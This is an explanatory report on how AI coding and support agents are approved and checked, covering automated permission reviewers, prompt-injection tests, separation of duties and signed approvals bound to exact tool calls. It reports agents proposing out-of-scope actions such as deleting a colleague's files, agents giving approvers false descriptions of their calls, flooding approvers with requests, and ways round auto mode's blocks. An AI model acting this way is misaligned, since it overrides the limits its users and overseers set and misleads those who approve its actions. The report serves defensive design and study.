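Even when the false refusal rate is low, most blocks can be mistakes. If 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, the system would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400 at these rates. Most wrong blocks do little damage, because the agent receives the refusal and can usually find another way to do the job.

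In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Independent researchers found the same weakness in a harder test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the automated reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The tasks involved routine operations such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and the requests were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch.

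In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Across all the tasks, the three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of unpermitted actions and blocked 10% to 37% of permitted ones. The results did not clearly show that the reviewers could distinguish the two.

This differs greatly from the 89% in Anthropic's experiment because the tests posed different problems. Anyone who reads a clearly dangerous command can see that it is bad, but deleting a file is an ordinary action, and whether it is wrong depends on who owns the file and what the user is allowed to delete. For 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, the rule that made them wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

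Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request, for instance that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user and to a particular component. They asked the reviewers to judge the recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-bounds actions approved: vague request | Same, with scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: vague request | Same, with scope stated |
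|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers had not simply become stricter. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the reviewer had no such effect. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to improve on Claude Code's standard reviewer only because it refused to answer in the second stage, and the harness counts a refusal as a block.

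The reviewers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-bounds actions on three occasions. Codex's reviewer sometimes approved an action after recognising that the user had not authorised it. It did this with 16 of 30 actions that it rated as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A retailer using a reviewer that reasoned this way would lose money, because most refund fraud involves small amounts.

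The scope statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken ones. They also added the statements to the user's request, whereas a retailer facing hostile users would have to supply the statements itself, as it would the restrictions in Hossain and colleagues' monitor.

### Attacks on the automated reviewer

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

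Trajectory Labs tested 72 cases of indirect prompt injection, each ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly all attacks without its help. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automated review. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated reviewer turned on. The reviewer evidently stopped most of the attacks that got past the model. However, OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the result.

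Attacks designed for a particular system can succeed more often than those in a fixed set of tests. On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another succeeded in three and four of five. These samples are too small to estimate the success rate usefully, but even one success shows that the zero in the commissioned test was not a guarantee.

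Willison had worried about a related case. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, and the tool that fetches them steals data. Every command looks like a normal part of the job. He concluded that it was better to run agents without access to anything they could seriously damage.

### What reviewing costs

Zhong and colleagues counted approval prompts on 112 simple tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting. Codex averaged 0.4 prompts per task, Claude Code 0.9, GitHub Copilot 1.3 and Google's Gemini 2.2. These are low estimates because the researchers always chose "don't ask again" when they could. A long session can include hundreds of operations.

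The participants in Yan's study who approved all 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds each. Answering 100 prompts would take 13 minutes at that speed, or 55 minutes at the 33 seconds people needed for Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen. The agent also has to wait for each answer. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

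Cutting the number of prompts does not save a proportional amount of time. A second group in Yan's study had a model that approved the actions it considered safe and referred the rest to people. This reduced the prompts from 18 to 10, but total time fell only from 142 to 120 seconds, probably because the remaining decisions were harder. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved 46% of them.

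Letting people write their own rules in advance worked worse. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and they stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan assigned some later participants directly to this group instead of at random, so the comparison is not fully reliable. Still, the result does not support the idea that users will protect themselves if given better controls.

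Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that reduces the work of reviewing an agent's changes by holding them in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still awaiting the user's decision. On 112 simple tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user interactions per task, and Claude succeeded about as often as without it. YoloFS can't undo a leaked password, so it still requires the user's approval before the agent reads sensitive files.

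Several companies use automated review for most work and have people review the rest. At Gusto, a payroll company, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, though that figure does not measure how many of the blocks were correct. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer there, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

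### A user who wants the harm

None of these tests included a user who wanted the harm. Yang and colleagues used only honest requests, and Zhong and colleagues excluded reports in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Anthropic built auto mode for four causes of dangerous actions, none of which is a hostile user: an overeager agent, an honest mistake, planted instructions and a model with goals of its own.

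Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has the same gap. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, or about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

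The users in that comparison chose their own mode. If others, like Kunsman, switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, the manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods caught harm equally well. More importantly, the comparison leaves out the harm that a hostile user causes. If an employee tells the agent to copy the customer database to a private server, the theft would not count because the employee explicitly asked for it.

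The classifier also treats the user's messages as a source of permission. This is reasonable when the aim is to keep the agent within its instructions, but it means that a hostile user can often authorise a harmful action just by describing it clearly. Anthropic has made some exceptions. For example, auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks.

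A user can get around that rule by typing the command directly or by leaving auto mode, which they can do in the terminal with Shift+Tab. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, so a hostile user who keeps trying will eventually see a prompt that they can approve themselves.

Administrators can set the mode in which everyone's sessions start, add actions that auto mode must never approve, or turn auto mode off. Setting a starting mode does not by itself stop employees from switching to another, and turning auto mode off would leave hostile employees approving their own commands. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's files cannot turn on auto mode, and if they try to turn off permission checks, the session starts with manual approval. These restrictions protect honest developers from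 hostile projects, but the company would need other protection against a hostile developer.

On a programmer's own computer this is a sensible design, since the programmer could do the same damage without an agent. The retailer is in a better position because its harness runs on its own servers, so a customer cannot switch the reviewer off. The retailer can also tell the reviewer never to accept a customer's word as permission. In the simulated shop of TACT-Bench, described earlier, a reviewer that knew the shop's policy prevented more than half of the unauthorised actions, but it also hindered many honest customers.

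Improving the approval screen prevents much less harm when the approver is a customer who may want the harmful action. The best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment led people to stop about 76% of harmful requests. If approvers wanted 80% of the harmful requests to go through and stopped 76% of the rest, they would stop only about 15% of all harmful requests.

An honest employee would catch more harmful actions, but perhaps not many more. Anthropic's testers were shown a plainly dangerous command and usually approved it. A false claim that a coffee grinder arrived broken looks the same as a true one, so even an employee who reads every word may be unable to tell them apart without a photograph or a delivery record.

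## Choosing an approver other than the requester

A customer who files a false claim will approve her own refund, however clear the approval screen is, so the retailer has to give the decision to someone else. It also has to verify the approver's identity, because an intruder who can pose as a customer may be able to pose as an employee too.

### The rule and its origins

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), recommended locking valuable data with two keys and giving the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the data. They called this separation of privilege, which banks already used for safe-deposit boxes, and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. Asking a customer to confirm her own refund twice does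 not meet the principle, because both approvals come from the same person.

David Clark and David Wilson applied a similar idea to office fraud in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military security. In their purchasing example, different employees order the goods, record the delivery and authorise the payment, so an employee who invents an order has no delivery record to support it. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that this fails when employees collude, and suggested assigning the jobs at random so that a conspirator cannot count on working with a friend.

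Separation of duties does not require permanent roles. A clerk can request refunds on Monday and approve refunds requested by others on Tuesday, as long as the harness rejects any refund whose requester and approver are the same person.

The US standards institute, NIST, lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, adds that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. At the retailer, an employee who maintains the list of approvers could add a friend to it, so any change to the list needs approval from someone who cannot edit it.

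### Who should decide

A good approver has authority over the resource, would suffer from a bad decision, and can check facts that the requester did not supply. The account holder meets all three conditions for a change of email address. A refund has no such approver, because the retailer bears the loss while the employee who decides loses nothing personally. The employee may also have a reason to approve the refund if the retailer judges staff by customer ratings or by how many claims they close.

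The party that bears the loss is not always obvious. If a customer's mother paid for an order with her own card, a refund to the customer's gift card gives the customer money that belonged to her mother. The retailer should send the refund to the mother's card or ask the mother first.

Some decisions need a trained reviewer because the owner cannot judge the action. The head of a sales department may own a database without being able to tell whether a command will erase it. An engineer can explain the command's effect, but the owner still has to give permission.

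The requester should never choose the approver. Suppose each of 50 employees independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest. An approver chosen at random has a 1% chance of being dishonest, but there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 is, and a dishonest requester who knows the staff will pick that person.

A requester can also choose an approver indirectly, by filing a claim when a friend is on duty or by withdrawing and resubmitting it until the friend receives it. If the harness assigns claims at random among 50 employees, the friend has a 2% chance of receiving any given submission and a 33% chance of receiving at least one of 20. The harness should therefore return a resubmitted claim to the employee who refused it, and handle appeals through a separate process.

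### Confirming the approver's identity

The harness should contact the approver using details that it held before the request. Meta's support assistant did not do this. But a thief may change the phone number on an account one day and the email address the next. The retailer can guard against this by using only details that have not changed for, say, 30 days.

The approval also has to travel through a channel that neither the requester nor the agent can write to. If the agent is a personal assistant that reads its owner's email, it can open an approval link that the harness emails to the owner, perhaps because of an instruction hidden in another message. The harness should send the request itself and accept an answer only through a login that the agent has no credentials for.

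An old login is weak evidence of who is at the keyboard now. An employee may have left a computer unlocked, or a thief may have copied the session. For a sensitive action, the approver should prove their identity again when deciding, for example with a hardware security key. A code sent by text message is weaker, because a thief can phone the account holder, pretend to work for the retailer and ask her to read it out. NIST's catalogue has separate entries for authentication through a second channel, repeated authentication and confirmation of a person's address.

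Approvals by phone or video are also risky because software can now imitate a person's voice and face. *NIST Is Right* (Khoury, 2026) recommends recording who approved an agent's authority, how the organisation obtained the approval and how confident it was of the person's identity. Khoury works for Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices, so his emphasis on analysing calls suits its business. The retailer can avoid much of the problem by refusing approvals by phone. If a manager calls to approve a refund, the employee can ask the manager to log in and approve it there.

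### Names, roles and relayed approvals

A display name proves nothing, as the false "Chris" showed on Discord, so the harness has to compare permanent account identifiers.

The harness should check an approver's current role in the staff directory rather than rely on the person's claim. A customer can say she is a store manager, and an employee who moved to another department last month may still believe he can approve refunds. The check should happen when the decision arrives, because a role stored at the start of a long task may be out of date by the end.

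Approvals relayed by another agent are harder to check. A finance agent might tell the retailer's support agent that a supervisor has agreed to a $1,200 refund. The finance agent may have misunderstood the supervisor, or a hidden instruction may have led it to invent the approval.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined whether common software for building agents can trace an agent's authority back to a person. They ran a test in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no way to do this by default. The protocol's rules partly link access to a user but do not trace authority that one agent passes to another.

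Dantuluri and Sundi built a service that issues a new signed token each time one agent hands work to another. The token can narrow the authority but never widen it, and only the receiving agent can use it. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised agent could carry out an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The size of the reduction depends on how narrowly the simulation defined each task, and both researchers work for a company that sells a similar product. The design would still help the retailer, because its harness could check that a supervisor had granted the authority instead of relying on the finance agent's claim, though it could not check whether the supervisor was honest.

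Amazon's experimental harness L3M deals with a narrower part of the problem. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes how the harness writes the sender and time on every message between agents. The tool for sending messages has no sender field, so an agent cannot enter a false sender. This establishes which agent sent a message but not whether the message is true, so L3M keeps permissions in a separate record. An agent can pass some of its permissions to agents it creates, but it cannot grant any to itself, and a message claiming that someone gave permission has no effect.

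Common standards for linking an agent's action to the person who approved it are unfinished. In a February 2026 draft paper from NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how to make this link. Their proposed project would begin with agents inside organisations, where the operator has more control, and leave public-facing agents such as the retailer's for later.

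### Approvers who want the harm

Fraud records show that collusion is a common problem for separation of duties. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, of people defrauding the organisations they worked for.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
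| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

In the category that includes false refunds at the till, more than half of the cases involved at least two people. Customers were accomplices less often than other employees or suppliers were, but the median loss was highest when a customer took part, at $372,000.

Given these figures, the retailer cannot safely assume that colleagues will rarely collude. But it cannot use them to estimate how likely an approver is to be dishonest, because they include only frauds that somebody detected and investigated. The figures also do not prove that adding an accomplice makes a fraud larger, since a large fraud may need more people.

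Choosing senior people as approvers or checking approvers' records offers limited protection. Managers committed 41% of the frauds, the same share as ordinary employees, but caused a median loss of $125,000, compared with $50,000 for employees. In 88% of cases, the main perpetrator had no known fraud charge or conviction. Examiners named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, so a button that lets a manager skip the second approval in an emergency deserves as much suspicion as the original request.

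An honest approver may also give in to pressure. ACFE reports that 11% of perpetrators had bullied or intimidated others. A junior employee will find it hard to refuse a refund her own manager requested, so the approver should be outside the requester's chain of command. The harness can also withhold the approver's name from the requester. Staff need a private way to report pressure. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds ACFE studied, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

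A hostile approver can also do harm by refusing. An employee might demand a bribe before approving a valid refund or turn down customers from a group he dislikes. The retailer can require a written reason, set a deadline and allow an appeal to a randomly assigned colleague. But an appeal gives a dishonest customer another chance. If each employee approves 11% of false claims and they judge independently, one appeal raises the customer's chance of success to 21%. Requiring two employees to both approve the claim on appeal keeps it to 12%.

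### What a second approver adds

For the largest refunds, the retailer could require two employees to approve. Suppose each is hostile with probability *q* and otherwise catches a harmful action at rate *d*. The action gets past one approver with probability

*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)

If the two approvers are independent and both must agree, it gets past them with probability *P*².

The table uses *q* = 0.01, which is an assumption. The lower catch rate, 13.6%, comes from Anthropic's coding test, and the higher one, 90%, represents a very good reviewer.

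| Arrangement | Harmful actions approved at *d* = 0.136 | Harmful actions approved at *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 87% | 11% |
| Two independent approvers | 75% | 1.2% |
| Two, if a hostile approver's partner is also hostile half the time | 75% | 1.6% |
| Two, if 5% of harmful requests would fool any honest reviewer | 75% | 5.4% |
| Any two of three independent approvers | 95% | 3.3% |

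When reviewers are as inattentive as those in the coding test, adding a second reviewer still lets three-quarters of harmful actions through. The retailer would do better to improve the evidence reviewers see. When reviewers are good, adding a second could reduce the harm by about nine-tenths, but only if the two are independent.

Shared information is the main obstacle. In the 5% example, each reviewer still catches 90% of harmful requests on average, but some false claims come with a convincing photograph and a clean order history. Both reviewers see the same photograph and approve. The result is 5.4%, more than four times the figure for independent reviewers.

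Shared habits have a similar effect. Each approver may check less carefully because the other is also checking or has already approved. Even the testers and the automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding test tended to miss the same commands. The retailer can reduce this overlap by hiding each approver's answer until both have decided and by giving them different evidence. One could examine the photograph while the other asks the delivery company about the parcel.

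Collusion matters more as honest reviewers improve. If honest reviewers caught 99% of harmful actions, two independent approvers would let through 0.04% of them. If a hostile approver's partner were also hostile half the time, 0.52% would get through, about 13 times as many. Nearly all of these would be approved by two hostile people, so training honest staff better would hardly change the figure. To reduce the risk of collusion, NIST suggests rotating joint approvers, in a control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*.

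The second approval also has to save more than it costs. With the invented figures used earlier to value one review, a second review gains the retailer about $0.19 per request, after the cost of mistaken refusals, if each reviewer independently catches 90% of harmful actions. If 5% of harmful requests would fool any reviewer, the second review loses the retailer about $0.02 per request.

Requiring both reviewers to agree also blocks more honest customers. If each wrongly refuses 10% of legitimate requests, two independent reviewers together refuse 19%. Requiring only two approvals out of three would cut this to 2.8% and prevent a single hostile approver from blocking a refund. But if each reviewer usually approves harmful actions, a majority of three is even more likely to approve them. In the table, 95% get through, compared with 87% for a single reviewer.

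### The European two-person rule

European law will require two people to check an AI system's output in one narrow case, remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the section of the AI Act on human oversight, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a face check at login.

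According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027. An amending law postponed the start date for high-risk systems, and its reasoning appears in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

According to the copy of the article published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the rule's reach will depend heavily on how governments use this exception.

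The rule mainly protects against mistaken matches. The accompanying explanation, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, justifies it by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. It allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to operate the system. An operator who wants to harass someone could therefore supply one of the two confirmations, leaving a single colleague to stop him. Requiring separate verification is still useful because it discourages the colleague from simply endorsing the operator's answer.

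### Agents that approve for one another

An operator short of staff may ask another agent to approve an action. L3M does this for actions that the harness can neither undo nor confine in advance. A reviewing model without tools reads the proposed action and the agent's reason for it, then judges whether the action is safe or dangerous. If the reviewer judges it safe, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, the agent can withdraw the action, find another method or defend its choice. The system refers the action to a person only if the agent and reviewer still disagree.

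Having a model review the agent's actions protects against some of the agent's mistakes. L3M treats a missing verdict as an objection, and an unattended session rejects disputed actions by default. But a hostile user may deceive both the agent and the reviewer. If a customer's false story convinces a support agent, the agent may repeat it as the reason for its action, and if the reviewer is convinced too, the action runs without any person seeing it. L3M also lets the reviewer be the same model as the agent, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Claude Code's reviewer avoids part of this problem because it does not see the agent's explanations.

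Eisenach and colleagues describe the review as an additional defence and rely on fixed permissions for firm limits. They assume that the person who settles disagreements is trustworthy, so their design does not address a hostile approver.

The retailer can use a reviewing agent to refuse refund requests or send them to an employee, but the reviewer's approval should not substitute for a permission the requester lacks. The customer should not be able to send the reviewer messages, and the reviewer should get its facts from the retailer's records.

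### Delay, privacy and people with nobody to ask

If an employee takes 70 seconds to review a large refund, approving 200 a day takes about four hours of work, or about eight if each refund needs two approvals. Customers may wait much longer than the review takes, because a claim filed at midnight isn't reviewed until someone starts work. NIST warns against dual approval where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. By the same reasoning, when someone reports a stolen account, the retailer can freeze purchases and changes at once and require further proof before lifting the freeze.

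Adding another approver also exposes private information to another person. An employee judging a damage claim may need the photograph and the delivery record but not the customer's full purchase history. Sending a request to confirm an account change to an old email address can be dangerous if a former partner controls that mailbox. The message could reveal that the customer is starting a new life, and the former partner could refuse the change. Account recovery needs an alternative for these cases, such as an identity check by trained staff who do not contact the old address.

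Small organisations have the most difficulty separating duties. In ACFE's data, those with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss, at $126,000. Only 41% of them had managers review accounts and transactions, compared with 79% of larger organisations. A shop with two employees can have each approve the other's refunds, but each will quickly learn that if they refuse a request, the other may refuse theirs. An outside accountant who checks a sample of refunds each month would catch some of the fraud, but only after the money was gone.

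A person using an agent at home may have no suitable second approver. She does not need one for decisions about her own files, because she has the authority to delete them. Confirming actions on a separate phone can still protect her from an intruder on her computer. It cannot protect other people from her, so when her agent asks a bank or shop to move other people's money, the bank or shop has to decide without relying on her approval.

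## Making an approval cover exactly one action and leave proof

Suppose the retailer has found an honest employee to approve large refunds. A customer wants to return one item from a $2,000 order, and the agent asks the employee to approve "a $600 refund to the original card". She agrees, but the payment system sends $1,600 to a gift card on the customer's account. The policy gate allowed the payment because the order was large enough to cover it and the gift card was an acceptable destination.

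Either the agent's description was already wrong when the employee read it, or the tool call changed after she approved it. The harness can prevent both by showing her the exact call and tying her approval to it. This tie, called binding, can also give the retailer evidence if an approver later denies approving the call.

### From tool call to signed approval

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that works this way. Step-up approval means asking for extra proof only before a risky action. ASU runs on a server that the agent cannot control, and it would handle the refund as follows:

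1. The agent proposes a refund. ASU writes the call in a standard form, with the order, amount, currency, destination and other details always in the same order and format.
2. ASU computes a digest of that text, a short string that acts as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing one digit of the amount gives a different one.
3. ASU builds an approval card from the standard form and shows it on the employee's phone. The agent's own explanation appears only in a separate box marked as untrusted.
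4. If the employee agrees, her phone signs the digest with a passkey.
5. ASU checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored in the first step. If nobody uses the approval in time, it expires.

A passkey consists of two linked keys. The private key stays on the employee's device, and she unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. Only the private key can produce its signatures, but anyone who has the matching public key can check them.

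In symbols, if Δ is the standard form and *H* is the function that computes digests, the digest of the call is *h* = *H*(Δ). The phone signs a value computed from several items:

*c* = *H*(*t*, *h*, *i*, *n*, *g*)

Here *t* is a fixed label for this kind of approval, *i* identifies the request, and *n* is a random number that ASU uses only once. If the approver also agrees to similar actions in the future, *g* is a digest of that wider permission. Because of *i* and *n*, a signature for one $600 refund cannot approve a second refund with identical details.

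The standard form should remove differences that don't matter and keep all the others. For instance, ASU writes email addresses in lower case. It rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list, and it allows only one amount per call, so it's clear which amount counts. Every program that checks the digest must also follow the same format. Kodathala and colleagues found that a similar design from Microsoft wrote some decimal numbers differently from the published standard, so a checker written in another programming language could reject a valid approval.

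*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes another design with much the same sequence. The design puts the action in standard form, checks that someone has authorised its exact effect, uses up the permission and only then runs it.

### A refund that differs from its description

If the agent had described a $1,600 refund to a gift card as a $600 refund to the original card, the approval card would still show $1,600 and the gift card. An honest employee could compare those details with the agent's description and refuse.

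If the agent submitted a different refund from the one the employee approved, its digest would not match the signed one and ASU would reject the call. If the agent tried to use the approval twice, the second attempt would fail because ASU had already marked the approval as used.

The expiry time limits how long a forgotten approval stays usable, but the facts can change before then. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission can become outdated while its credential is still valid. For example, another employee might refund the same item by hand while the agent's request is waiting. The harness should therefore run the policy gate again just before it pays.

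If a payment system stops responding, the harness may have marked a single-use approval as used without confirmation that the money went out. It should check the payment record before prompting the employee to approve the refund again, or the customer could receive two refunds, each with a valid signature.

### The precedent in European payments

European rules for remote payments already require a form of binding that regulators call dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code that authorises a payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. This prevents someone from using a code meant for a $20 purchase to send $2,000 elsewhere.

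An agent's actions often have other important details, such as a refund's order and destination or an email's text and full list of recipients. In one of the study's simulations, 20% of attacks succeeded when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. Both versions bound the approval to every detail of the call, so the difference came from what the simulated approver could see.

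### Seven properties and ten runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that a step-up approval needs. They checked for six of them in ten runtimes, the software packages that developers use to run agents. They tested nine and inspected the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One runtime, smolagents, had no built-in approval step.

| Property | What it means for a refund | What the audit found |
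|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agent cannot read, produce or answer the approval | Nearly all the approval steps ran where the agent could reach them |
| Binding | The refund that runs is the one the approver signed | Of eight mechanisms tested, three passed, one partly passed and four failed |
| Single use | An approval expires and causes at most one payment | Two passed; in five, restoring an earlier saved state allowed a second use |
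| Trusted display | Trusted software builds the card, and different refunds produce different cards | Most runtimes left the display to the developer |
| Later proof | An outsider can check which key signed which refund | None produced a signed record |
| Limited grants | Agreeing to "similar" refunds covers only what the approver fixed, within set limits | Not part of the audit |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval by sending many requests | None of the seven mechanisms tested limited requests |

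Runtimes that looked alike to an approver had different results in the audit. OpenAI's Agents SDK, the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK and AutoGen's approval step for running code passed the binding test. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and an approval step in CrewAI failed it. Google's ADK rejected mismatched approvals, but someone who could edit its stored sessions could still change the action.

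If the retailer stores paused refunds in an ordinary database, a hostile employee who can edit it could change a refund's destination after an honest colleague approves it. A signature over the digest would expose the change, provided the harness checks the signature before paying.

The findings on the display and later proof are weaker than the rest because Kodathala and colleagues judged those properties from code and documentation, without running tests. They tested the approval steps as the developers had documented them, and a careful company could add the missing protections itself. A retailer should check for each property separately, because a runtime that pauses reliably may still lack binding or a usable record.

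### How much the card and the binding helped

The study simulated four kinds of attack that took place after approval. ASU blocked all of them, while they succeeded every time against a system whose approvals named only a session. This is expected, since ASU rejects any call that differs from the signed one, but it is also the study's most dependable result because it does not rely on the approver noticing anything.

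False descriptions are harder to handle because the approver has to spot the problem. Kodathala and colleagues tested this on 609 pairs of tasks and planted instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it proposed the planted action. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approval card contained the agent's description, and 3% of the time when ASU built the card from the tool call. The attacks in that 3% all involved actions that the policy allowed without approval.

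The approver in this test was a program that compared every detail on the card with what the user's task required, so it was more reliable than any person. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was shown. For that approver, the success rate was 54% with either card but fell to 5% when ASU removed the explanation. Leaving out the explanation is therefore safer if approvers might rely on it.

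Kodathala and colleagues also asked 15 language models from nine companies to approve or refuse 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent's description left out a second recipient. All 15 models approved when they saw the description and refused when they saw the card.

| What the model saw | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
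|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| A card built from the tool call | 98% | 16% |

Every model improved with the card, and the weakest still refused 90% of the harmful actions. The 16% false refusal rate is partly due to the test, which replaced the contents of messages and files with placeholder text that appeared on the card but not in the description. Of the 103 refusals of harmless actions, 88 cited the placeholder. Without those, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%.

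The models could do this well because they knew what the user had asked for and the user was honest. But a dishonest customer's false claim would match the card perfectly.

None of these approvers were people, so ASU's 3% and 98% are poor predictions of how an employee would perform. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the clearest screen still approved 7 of the 40 harmful requests in which the call itself showed the violation, and 22 of the 80 in which the violation depended on earlier steps.

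### Assumptions behind the proof

Kodathala and colleagues also checked ASU's design with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols. It confirmed the design's binding and single use for any number of sessions, but some of the results, including that the approver had agreed to the action that ran, depend on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the trusted part of the card.
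- Only the rightful owner can register the first passkey on an account.
- The page that shows the card asks the phone to sign the same action.

When the researchers removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack.

The assumption about the page matters because a passkey does not display what it signs. The employee sees a web page, and her phone signs the value that the page supplies. Whoever controls the page could show her one refund and get her signature for another. In ASU, the agent cannot do this because it does not control the page, but the organisation that runs the page could.

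### No measured gain from a second device

Asking for approval on a phone is less convenient than showing the same card on the computer where the agent runs, and it had no measurable benefit in the study. The two arrangements gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version had an option to approve similar actions in future.

However, the experiments could not have found the main benefit of a separate phone, because the simulated attackers never took control of the computer's screen. An attacker who did could alter a card shown there but not one shown on the phone. The phone also holds the key that signs the approval. A retailer that already shows its cards on a secure staff computer and keeps the signing key in separate hardware may gain little by adding a phone.

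Flooding the approver with requests remained a problem. The simulated approver sometimes missed a harmful detail, so without a limit on requests, an agent that kept asking always got approval eventually. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but these attacks still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. That rate depends on how often the researchers assumed an approver would miss something. A valid signature shows only that someone approved the last request, so the record should also include the refusals before it.

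Approving similar actions in advance reduces the number of requests, but one careless approval can then cover later actions too. For a simulated approver who agreed without reading 30% of the time, this option raised the success rate of an attack on such permissions from 30% to 70%. For a more attentive approver, it cut the success rate from 20% to zero. The retailer should not offer this option for large refunds, since each needs its own evidence.

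### A card for agents that use websites

Many agents fill in forms on ordinary websites rather than calling a refund tool with labelled fields. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval step for this case. Just before the browser submits a form, trusted code reads the form's real destination, recipient and amount. It shows them in the browser's own frame, which the web page cannot alter, and highlights the button to refuse. When the browser sends the form, it compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops if they differ.

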